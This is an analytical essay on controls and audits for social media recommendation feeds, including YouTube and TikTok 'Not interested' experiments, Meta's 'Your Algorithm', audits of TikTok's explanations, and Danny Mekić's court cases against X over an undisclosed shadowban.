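Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, tau averaged 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on only about 53% of pairs. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

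That conclusion is too strong. X had already chosen these few hundred posts from everything on the service, and that choice could reflect a person's values even if the order within the set does not. The value ranking also left out things people may reasonably care about, such as who wrote a post. X's filtering limits the sliders as well, because turning up the achievement slider has no effect if X supplies no posts about achievement. A platform could apply the weights earlier, when it gathers candidates, and the effect would probably be larger.

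### Feeds that differ from the engagement ranking more than chance

A tau near zero is roughly what a random shuffle would produce. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found a sharper disagreement among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news. In a survey with mock social media content, they said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. In an interview, they then arranged a news feed according to the values they thought should guide it.

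The resulting feeds were less similar to an engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds were. Kim and colleagues measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists from the top down and gives more importance to the first few places. At each depth d, it takes the share of posts that the two top-d lists have in common, A(d), and then forms a weighted average:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p × A(2) + p² × A(3) + …]

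The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly importance falls from one place in the list to the next, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top places. The invented example below uses a p of 0.8 and compares several orders of the same four posts with an engagement ranking of A, B, C, D. Because the lists all contain the same posts, they overlap completely from the fourth place on.

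| Order compared with A, B, C, D | Overlap in top 1 | In top 2 | In top 3 | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Random order, on average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Swapping the top two posts lowers the score much more than swapping the bottom two, which makes sense for a feed because many people see only the top. The important comparison is with a random order, which puts some of the most engaging posts near the top by chance. A feed that scores lower than the random order must place those posts further down, as the reversed list does. The participants therefore partly reversed the engagement ranking when they arranged the news, rather than just ignoring it.

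Some features of the study made this striking result more likely. Participants arranged the feed for a hypothetical person, not for themselves. Kim and colleagues chose this design to discourage answers meant to look good, but it may have added a different bias, since people often choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves. They also excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. The result therefore can't show how common such a gap is among young adults. If the most engaging posts in the set also came from the least reliable sources, anyone choosing for accuracy would have produced a low overlap.

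Participants balanced accuracy and diversity against what would interest the person they had in mind, rather than simply picking the most reputable news. They also considered that person's social circumstances. They judged their feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. Only a test in which people use such a feed for themselves could show whether they would open it every morning.

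### Correcting a feed while reading it

Pilot, a system built by Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) on top of Bluesky, lets people correct a feed as they read it, whereas with interviews or sliders they have to describe a feed before they see it. Pilot stores explicit rules and applies them in a fixed way, rather than inferring preferences from ordinary behaviour. A language model can label the topics of posts and suggest rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them. The model does not rank the posts.

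Seven people tried an early version with filters and numeric weights. They tended to use filters when they were sure, for example to remove every post by a certain author, and weights when they wanted more or less of something. Keywords often didn't work for them. One person who wanted less politics couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead.

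Ten people, two of whom had tried the early version, then compared three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes. The basic version had buttons on each post, ranging from "prefer" to "rarely show", similar to the feedback buttons on existing platforms. The middle version added keyword and author filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences. The full version added matching by meaning, weights, topic labels on each post, explanations and a history that people could roll back. All three used the same ranking method. The table shows how many of the ten agreed with each statement.

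| Statement | Basic | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict what a change would do | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trusted how the system interpreted me | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls interfered with reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The basic buttons recorded what participants thought of a post but not why. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. The system made this kind of mistake with seven of the ten participants. In the full version, participants could click the part of a post they were reacting to. On a post about Elon Musk and podcasts, for example, one participant could ask for less of one topic and more of the other.

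The middle version's keywords were too literal. When one person excluded a dietary term, the filter removed every post that mentioned it, which emptied the feed. In the full version, switching the same rule to match by meaning restored the feed. Another participant asked for academic papers and got the keyword "academic", which few papers contain.

More controls did not always mean more effort. Four people found a less capable version more demanding, because they had to keep fixing its mistakes or couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Goyal and colleagues argue that what people experience as effort is mostly uncertainty about whether an action will do what they meant. This fits the complaints about having to press "Not interested" repeatedly. It also suggests that the number of buttons on a screen is a poor measure of how hard a feed is to control.

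Neither the simple buttons nor the full set of tools let people ask directly for variety. Six participants wanted a more varied or balanced feed, and one wanted the algorithm to ignore them about 10% of the time. Rules about single posts can't express this, because variety depends on the whole feed. This may also be why some people got repetitive feeds after Popowski and colleagues' interview, since that system also evaluated each post separately.

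A study of ten people can reveal problems that designers missed, but it is too small to show which version is best. Everyone started with the basic version. Five then used the middle version before the full one, and three of them preferred the middle version. The other five used the full version before the middle one, and four of them preferred the full version. Seven of the ten therefore preferred whichever of the two richer versions they tried first. Goyal and colleagues see signs of loss aversion among people who had to give up the full version's features, but novelty or tiredness could also have influenced preferences. Most participants came from university and other Slack groups, and eight worked or studied in science and technology, so they were probably more comfortable writing rules than most TikTok users.

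Even these volunteers doubted they would do much of this at home. Five said curating a feed conflicted with their reason for opening it. One would rather close the tab and go to Reddit. Three noticed a fault during the session, knew how to fix it and chose not to. Seven expected to press the quick buttons constantly but to open the list of preferences only every week or two, mainly to correct the buttons' effects. One of them predicted that these quick reactions would gradually make the feed worse.

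Willingness to put effort into a feed also depended on its subject. One participant would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. Experiments that let people choose a subject they care about, as Popowski and colleagues' did, may therefore overstate the effort people would put into their everyday feeds.

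## Audits of the feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

Most people who tried Pilot expected to rely on its quick buttons and open the detailed settings only occasionally. YouTube and TikTok have had similar buttons for years, and outside researchers have tested whether pressing them changes the feed. Two studies from about the same time reached seemingly contradictory results on YouTube's "Not interested" button. In one, it prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and in the other it removed 88%.

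### Volunteers and scripted accounts

Some audits recruit real users, who install a browser extension that records what the platform recommends to them. The extension can also run an experiment by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a button. Volunteers have long viewing histories and mixed tastes, so the results reflect ordinary use. But researchers can't control what else the volunteers do. If someone rejects a video about broken bones and watches three similar ones the next day, it is hard to tell whether the button failed.

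A sock-puppet audit uses artificial accounts. Researchers script two accounts to behave identically except for the action under test, and record what the platform shows each of them. The results apply only to the scripted behaviour, which leaves out most of what people do in an app.

Scripts can also seek out one kind of content more consistently than any person. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, bring more of a chosen kind of video. On TikTok it obtained twice as much negative content about mental health as a comparison run did. This is useful to a regulator checking whether an account can get harmful material by seeking it, but it is weak evidence of how much ordinary users see.

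### Mozilla's randomised button

The volunteer study is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 users of its RegretsReporter extension and surveyed 2,757 of them. The extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video that YouTube recommended.

The button did different things for different groups of volunteers. For some, it pressed YouTube's own "Not interested" in the background. For others, it pressed "Don't recommend channel" or "Dislike", or removed a video from the watch history. 9to5Google reported that a control group's button sent YouTube nothing. This is a good design because people in every group pressed a button when they disliked something, so the comparison doesn't confuse the button's effect with differences in taste between people who complain and people who don't.

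Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the same person had already rejected. It used research assistants and a machine-learning model to judge whether pairs of videos were similar. The result for each button is the percentage of bad recommendations it prevented. For example, if the control group got 100 bad recommendations and another group got 57 under the same conditions, that group's button prevented 43%.

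That was the best result, for "Don't recommend channel". Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These figures come from the pairs that the research assistants assessed.

One volunteer's timeline illustrates the failures. In December 2021, this person rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones, and the extension removed it from the watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos with similarly worded titles, about the grandmother again and about people who had swallowed glow sticks, silica gel or a snow globe.

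Survey respondents said that the controls did not change their recommendations at all, and Mozilla's summary makes the same claim. Mozilla's own data do not support it. A user could miss an 11% reduction, but a 43% reduction is a real effect, and the summary states elsewhere that the controls have some influence.

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken into account how its systems work. The first point is partly fair, because a button that offers to show less of something shouldn't have to remove it entirely. But Mozilla measured reductions, and 11% is a poor result even by that standard. YouTube also didn't tell users in its reply how large a change to expect.

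### Forty rounds of "Not interested"

Liu, Wu and Resnick got much better results from the same button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They ran 140 sock puppets in August 2022, so YouTube probably had not changed much since Mozilla collected its data.

In the first phase, which the researchers called the stain phase, each account watched 40 videos on one topic, each for up to 30 minutes. The four topics were the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the American political right. In the scrub phase that followed, each account used a single method for 40 rounds to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. In each round, accounts using the "Not interested" button loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video on the topic, if there was one, and refreshed the page. Other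 accounts used other buttons, watched neutral news or did nothing. The researchers ran five accounts for each combination of method and topic, and recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video.

On accounts that used "Not interested", the topic's share of the homepage fell from 18% to 0 for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for antitheism, from 28% to 10% for the left and from 26% to 2% for the right. These are relative falls of 100%, 95%, 64% and 92%, or 88% on average. Each share is based on about 50 recommendations, so 2% is a single video. The topics weren't fading by themselves, because their share rose by about a third on the accounts that did nothing.

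| Button | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies nearly agree about "Don't recommend channel" and disagree most about "Not interested", which ranked last in one and first in the other. The channel button worked as labelled. After 40 rounds, channels the account had rejected supplied at most 2% of its recommendations, and almost all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. The button would therefore satisfy someone who was tired of one presenter, but not of the whole subject.

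No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts always collected these from the same video, which was on the unwanted topic, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the video being watched affects these recommendations more than the account's earlier activity does. If so, a person who opens an antitheist video will see more of them beside it, even after rejecting many on the homepage.

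The researchers also surveyed American adults who use YouTube, and adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult audience. They estimate that 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. Only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel", but its users rated it 4.1. Users, like Mozilla, thus ranked the channel button as more effective. Its effect is easier to notice, because users can see whether a blocked channel comes back.

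Making the button more visible would help users become aware of it. According to Liu and colleagues, Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was plainly visible on the recommendation.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

TikTok, which also faces a European Commission case, is harder to audit because most people use its phone app and because the feed responds to every second of viewing. Two accounts running the same script soon get different videos, so their histories diverge. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by cloning accounts.

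The TikTok app reports which videos an account has watched and for how long. The researchers recorded these reports, altered them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and resent them. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. To check this, the researchers cloned a cooking fan's account four times and requested the next 200 videos for each clone without sending any further viewing reports. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than new accounts did.

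Cloning allows a fair comparison between, say, pressing "Not interested" and continuing to watch, because both accounts start with the same history. The researchers ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A second account skipped everything.
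2. In the second phase, four clones of the interested account tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped every video, and two pressed "Not interested" on each video about the topic.
3. In the third phase, one account of each pair carried on as before, and the other started watching videos on the topic again.

ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and other text. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 95% of the time, but it missed around a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low. Comparisons between accounts should be less affected because the same classifier labelled the videos for all of them.

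TikTok personalised the feeds quickly. During the first phase, 44.5% of the videos shown to the cooking accounts were about cooking, 44.5% of those shown to the betting accounts were about betting, and 38% of those shown to the fitness accounts were about fitness. For the accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other topics.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a separate cooking test with a third group of clones that kept watching. Each group had two accounts, for a total of 400 videos per group.

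| What the accounts did | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share | Reduction compared with watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% | – |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The reductions are relative to the first group, so skipping gives (30.5 − 16) ÷ 30.5 = 0.475 and the button gives (30.5 − 4.75) ÷ 30.5 = 0.844. The accounts that pressed the button ended up with a share not significantly different from that of an account with no personalisation. This took only about ten presses each, as the two accounts had 19 cooking videos between them.

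To find out whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers used a two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between two shares by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the share in both groups combined. For skipping against "Not interested", p is (64 + 19) ÷ 800, or 0.104. The denominator is 0.0216, and the difference between the shares is 0.16 − 0.0475 = 0.1125, so z is about 5.2. At the 99% confidence level the researchers chose, a z above 2.58 is significant.

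This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test treats the 400 videos as independent draws. They come from only two accounts, and what an account does with one video affects the next. If this dependence made the 400 videos equivalent to only 100 independent ones, z would halve to 2.6, which is barely significant. The repeated runs are better evidence that the effect is real.

The comparison between skipping and pressing "Not interested" is also imperfect. The skipping accounts skipped everything, so TikTok had no sign that they disliked cooking more than anything else. A person who skips cooking videos but watches football might get rid of cooking faster. The accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched each video on the topic first, so the button worked even though they had just sent TikTok a strong sign of interest.

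### When the account starts watching again

In the full experiment, the accounts that pressed "Not interested" got significantly fewer videos on the topic than the accounts that skipped those videos in 10 of the 15 runs. In the third phase, the researchers looked for a "relapse", in which an account that went back to watching the topic got significantly more of it than its twin that kept rejecting it.

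| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Altogether, there were 11 relapses in 15 runs after skipping and 5 in 15 after "Not interested". Each run compared only two accounts, so the counts depend on the significance threshold. If the account that kept rejecting the topic got 10 videos on it out of 200, the other account needed at least 25 for the run to count as a relapse. Some runs may therefore have had relapses too small to count. The lower figures for sports betting are also weak evidence that the topic is easier to escape, because there were only five runs per topic.

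The count may be lower after "Not interested" because the button had removed most cooking videos from the feed, leaving the account few to go back to watching. A user would still benefit from that, but the experiment doesn't show whether TikTok continues to act on a press of the button or whether the press only reduces the opportunities to watch such videos for a while.

This is close to the paired-account test of priority. A platform promises less with a "Not interested" button than with a pause or an exclusion, so a relapse in the recommendations doesn't break any promise. It may even be welcome if the person has taken up cooking again. It is much worse for someone who is trying to give up betting, watches one betting video late at night and then gets more of them. In terms of the two-selves model, the reflective self pressed the button and the impulsive self watched the video. In a third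 of the runs, watching the video at least partly undid the effect of pressing the button.

TikTok users also have to find the button, which is in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video. Few people would look under "Share" for a way to stop seeing something. TikTok's advice on curating the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". Kaplan and colleagues did not test how many people can find the button.

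The audit accounts had a single interest and never developed a new one. Real users would find other things to watch, which might displace the unwanted topic sooner. They are also less persistent than a script that responds to every cooking video. Kaplan and colleagues accept that people who say the button did nothing for them may be right, because a statistically significant change can still fall short of what a user expected.

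### Why the results differ

Repetition probably explains much of the gap between 11% and 88%. Mozilla looked at what happened after a volunteer rejected a particular video, while Liu and colleagues' accounts had up to 40 chances to press the button. If each press reduced the topic's remaining share by 5%, one press would hardly be noticeable, but 40 would reduce the share by 87% (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The real accounts often had nothing left to reject and so pressed fewer than 40 times, so each press must have reduced the share by somewhat more than 5%.

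Mozilla's volunteers also kept using YouTube. Some will have watched videos like the ones they had rejected, as Liu and colleagues point out, or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. The sock puppets watched nothing while they pressed "Not interested". The relapses on TikTok make this explanation more plausible, since they show that later viewing can weaken the button's effect, at least on that platform. I would not treat the volunteers' continued viewing as a flaw in Mozilla's study, though, because a control that works only for people who stop watching videos is of limited use.

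The results also depend on where the researchers looked. Mozilla's button appeared on every recommended video, whereas the 88% applies only to the homepage. If half of a volunteer's recommendations appeared on the pages of other videos, and the button had no effect there, an 88% fall on the homepage would be a 44% fall overall.

Each percentage also depends on its baseline. Mozilla compared groups of people who all kept using the site as they liked. Liu and colleagues compared each account with itself before the scrub phase. In the TikTok cooking test, the button's effect is 84% compared with accounts that kept watching cooking videos, but 70% compared with accounts that skipped them. Someone who has lost interest in cooking would presumably skip the videos anyway, so 70% is the better estimate of what the button adds for them.

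The studies also define an unwanted video differently, which may help explain why they disagree so much about "Not interested". Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad only if it resembled a particular rejected video. The closest matches to the cookie-dough video are other episodes with the same kind of title, so blocking the channel is a good way to stop them. Liu and colleagues counted every video from any channel on a list for the topic. By that measure, blocking one antitheist channel leaves all the others, and a button that affects the whole topic does better. Both definitions are reasonable, since a user may want to avoid either videos like the one they rejected or the whole topic.

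### Facebook's "Your Algorithm"

Meta's newest control lets people say which of these they mean. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced two simple buttons, "Show more" and "Show less", which Meta later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing "Show more" temporarily raised a post's ranking score, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*.

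In an engineering article from the same time, Meta (2022) described the difficulty of using such feedback. Button presses provide far fewer examples than likes and other interactions, which provide billions. The engineers had to train a model on this smaller amount of data and fit it into a system that already used thousands of signals. Meta still considered button presses a uniquely helpful signal.

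Meta first launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025, and extended it to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Users see a list of topics the system has inferred they like, and can add or remove topics. The Facebook version, announced in October 2026, also accepts requests in the user's own words, for both the main feed and Reels.

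Social Media Today's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook has also added a follow-up question. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This could prevent misreadings like those Pilot's basic buttons led to.

According to Trattner, Meta combines written requests with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026), reporting on the company's technical explanation in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, writes that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

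A temporary boost makes sense for some requests. Someone who adds gardening and then watches gardening videos will keep getting them after the boost ends, because their behaviour now supports the request. But someone who adds French lessons and keeps scrolling past them to watch comedy may stop seeing them. Whether that is a failure depends on which the person would rather have, and the earlier dispute about stated and revealed preferences applies here too. Persistence matters more for removals, because if a removal wore off, the topic would return without the user asking for it. The limited period that Hutchinson reports concerns added interests, and removals may work differently.

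Early coverage of the Facebook feature relies on Meta's own descriptions, and there may be no independent test yet. The YouTube and TikTok audits don't show whether the feature works, because they tested other companies' buttons rather than written requests.

### How to test whether a request lasts

A demonstration within one session would only show that the system reacts quickly. A test of whether a request keeps its effect has to run for weeks and separate the influence of time from that of the user's later behaviour. This requires four groups of accounts with similar histories. Two groups ask Facebook to remove a topic, such as diet videos, and two make no request. In each pair, one group later watches some diet videos and the other doesn't. The table gives invented figures for the share of diet videos in the feed.

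| | Day 1 | Day 30, without watching diet videos | Day 30, after watching diet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Asked to remove the topic | 4% | 12% | 27% |
| Effect of the request | 16 points | 8 points | 3 points |

In this example, the request loses half its effect with time alone and most of the rest once the account watches diet videos. Watching diet videos raises their share on any account, so without the groups that made no request, a tester might wrongly attribute the whole rise from 4% to 27% to the request losing its effect.

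Both watching groups should see the same number of diet videos, which the scripts could open through search or direct links. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as the TikTok experiment, where accounts that had got rid of a topic had fewer chances to watch it.

The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos. Suppose the share of diet videos varies between similar accounts with a standard deviation of four percentage points. A test would then need about 10 accounts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 63 per group for a two-point difference. Kaplan and colleagues' relapse comparisons had one account per group.

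Testers should settle the wording of the request before the test, because a share of 12% on day 30 might count as a reduction but clearly not as an exclusion. They should also check whether a deleted interest reappears in the list that Facebook shows the user. Meta's *User Control* notes that the available controls vary by region and device, so a result from American Android phones may not hold for iPhones in Germany.

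These audits would be laborious for outsiders. To clone accounts, Kaplan and colleagues had to get past the encryption that protects the TikTok app's traffic and obtain valid signatures for their altered reports, and a company can change such defences at any time. Mozilla has asked YouTube for better data access and has asked lawmakers to give legal protection to researchers who do this kind of work. Meta could run the same comparison without fake accounts by recording how much of a removed topic consenting users see one day, one month and three months after their request.

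## Tests of explanations and complaint procedures

Researchers audit a button by comparing what the feed shows when the button is pressed and when it is not. An explanation such as "you commented on similar videos" is harder to audit because it is a claim about a calculation that only the company can see. Outsiders can still catch some false explanations by comparing the stated reason with the account's activity, or by changing the supposed cause on a copy of the account and checking whether the recommendations change.

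### Comparing the reason with the account's history

In December 2022, TikTok (2022) announced a feature called "Why this video". A user opens a video's share panel and taps a question mark to see why the video was recommended. Social Media Today noted that TikTok introduces the list of reasons with the words "may include". This wording protects TikTok from most criticism, because TikTok does not claim that any listed reason actually applied.

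*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used sock-puppet accounts to test the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos, comparing them with data about each video and with the accounts' own behaviour. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. TikTok's qualifier "may include" does not excuse this error, because there were no comments for TikTok to consider.

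Other reasons were uninformative rather than false. TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Even if that is always true, it doesn't explain why users got this video rather than one of the thousands of others popular in their country.

Checking an account's history can show that an explanation is false, but not that it gives the actual reason for a recommendation. Suppose someone watches 50 cooking videos to the end, comments on one of them, and is then recommended another cooking video. The explanation "You commented on similar videos" is true, but the recommendation may be due entirely to the watching.

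The check also assumes that researchers know which actions the platform counted. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet audits in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and then requested the data TikTok held on their accounts. The data suggested that TikTok may have ignored explicit actions, such as likes, in some tests. A researcher could therefore accept the explanation "you liked similar videos" as accurate when TikTok had discarded the likes. The account that never commented avoids this problem because it had no comments to discard.

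Mousavi and colleagues' result is more than two years old, and TikTok may have changed its explanations since. Mosnar and colleagues found that audits of TikTok go out of date quickly. An audit published in 2022 had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but when they repeated it in early 2025, watching videos had the most influence. The repeat took about nine person-months and covered what drives the recommendations, not how TikTok explains them.

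More recently, in *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate examples of such explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Participants' prior knowledge of algorithms affected the ratings more than the platform or the style of explanation did. Such ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reason actually produced the recommendation.

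### Changing the supposed cause

Researchers can get closer to the real reason for a recommendation by experimenting, for example with cloned TikTok accounts like those Kaplan and colleagues used to test the "Not interested" button. To test the explanation "you commented on similar videos", researchers could have some clones comment on cooking videos and others not, then count the cooking videos each group receives.

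But commenting takes time, and the video usually keeps playing while someone types. Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok personalises more strongly when an account watches a video for longer or more than once. The clones that don't comment therefore have to watch for as long as those that do. The figures below are invented.

| What the clones did with ten cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
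|---|---|
| Skipped them | 20 |
| Watched each for 20 seconds | 38 |
| Watched each for 60 seconds | 48 |
| Watched each for 60 seconds and commented | 50 |

Comparing the last group with the 20-second group would suggest that commenting added 12 videos. But commenting added only two compared with the 60-second group, so the explanation would be nearly useless even though the account had commented. Running pairs of accounts that behave identically, as Mosnar and colleagues also did, would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

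Removing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose a post needs a score of 0.5 to appear, and following its author and watching similar posts each add 0.6. If researchers remove either cause alone, the post still appears, and they might conclude that neither mattered. They also have to remove both together. With five possible causes there are 32 combinations to test, so an outside audit can test only a few causes thoroughly.

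Researchers outside TikTok can't determine why one person saw a particular video, because TikTok may never show that video to the cloned accounts they use for testing. They can only test whether a type of reason tends to be true. Only the company can test the reason given for a single video, by re-ranking the original candidate videos without the stated factor.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) proposes generating more detailed explanations by using a person's earlier activity to work out which recommendations are personalised. Mosnar and colleagues summarise its results as showing that only about 30–50% of the videos TikTok recommended were personalised to the user's interests and interactions. For many of the others, "we are trying something new on you" might be the most accurate explanation. But even if a video resembles someone's history, that doesn't prove the history caused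 the recommendation, so researchers would have to test these explanations in the same way.

### What published code lets outsiders check

Outsiders can use ranking code to answer more general questions. For example, they can use X's published code and weights to check whether X lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and to calculate how a new weight would reorder posts if the predictions stayed the same.

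To reproduce a real feed, an outsider would also need the model's predictions, which depend on its learned weights and on data about the viewer and the posts. Learned weights are the numbers inside the model that come from training, and they are different from the weights that the company assigns to likes and replies.

In the earlier example, the holiday photo ranks above the political remark when a reply has a weight of 5. It would still rank higher at a weight of 10, by 0.40 to 0.30, if the chance of a reply to the remark were 5% instead of 8%. Someone who sees only the order of the posts therefore can't confirm that the company is using the weight it published.

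A ranking formula is also only part of the software that decides who sees a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes the algorithms that process content from those that spread it, and says the first group changes more often. Software that detects banned material can hide a post whatever its ranking score would have been.

Meta's system cards describe its ranking systems in words. Researchers can use them to decide which signals to ask about, but the cards contain no formula to run. Researchers can test a description only by experimenting on the feed, and only if it is specific enough for the results to contradict it.

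Even complete code would not show what happened to particular posts. In February 2026, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give researchers access to public data connected with Hungary's April election, including the reach and engagement of posts, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). MyJoyOnline quotes Elon Musk's reply: "We are open-sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." The researchers wanted a record of how many people the posts had reached, which the code does not contain.

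### Danny Mekić's missing account

A user who suspects that a platform has restricted their account needs a record of what the platform did to it. Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate and privacy activist, spent two and a half years in dispute with X over such a record. His case went through all five steps of contesting a decision: notice, reason, channel, review and effect.

On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automatic detection system flagged it. For the next few days, X hid his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. His name also stopped appearing as a suggestion when other users tried to mention him.

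X did not notify him. He found out when other users told him they couldn't find his account. He then tried to object. He said that X's contact form indicated there was no restriction, and that a second form, which he found through a search engine, returned an error when he reported a "shadowban", the common name for an undisclosed cut in visibility. The only email address he could find was on an English-language page that the Dutch site didn't link to.

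On 16 October, after a further review, X decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling Mekić. The review was quick and reached the right result, but he still didn't know what X had done or why. He brought two cases, one under the DSA and one under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

In the DSA case, X argued that it had given him the required reasons in three messages. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected all three in its order of 5 July.

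| Date of message | What X told him | Court's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | A specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases" | None of the required information |
| 14 November 2023 | X scans posts for child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach | No proof that he received it, and too general in any case |
| 12 January 2024 | Which post had triggered the restriction, and that X had lifted it | No account of how far the restriction went or how to challenge it |

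X also argued that the duty to give reasons covers only limits on specific posts, and that it had restricted a whole account. The court answered that restricting an account necessarily restricts the posts in it. It also did not accept the platform's size as an excuse, because the DSA places extra duties on large platforms.

Mekić won only part of what he asked for. The court found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, but refused to make a formal declaration or order a new statement of reasons, because he already had most of the information and was already in court. It ordered X to provide him with a working contact point or pay a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000. It also awarded him $1.87, about six days of his subscription. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as the first damages award under the DSA, but the court based it on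 X's breach of its contract with a paying customer, so someone with a free account would have had no subscription fee to recover.

### What X had to disclose

The data protection case gave Mekić much more. In an order of 4 July, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) gave X one month to provide a full answer to his request for his data, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X had to disclose:

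- the personal data it held about him, with enough context for him to check whether X had used it correctly and lawfully
- the identity of the third parties with which it had shared his data
- the factors behind the automated restriction, in enough detail for him to understand and challenge it
- any reputation scores and labels attached to his account
- his record in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account in order of date

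X denied using reputation scores and labels, but Mekić had submitted screenshots showing labels on accounts, and the court found the denial unconvincing. The court refused his request for information about a blacklist because he hadn't shown that he was on one. His right of access did not extend to the algorithm that had examined his post.

X also argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision, since people had set the detection system's parameters. The court disagreed, holding that human involvement counts only if a person assesses the particular restriction, considers all the relevant data and has the power to change the result. If any human input into the design were enough, hardly any decision would qualify as automated.

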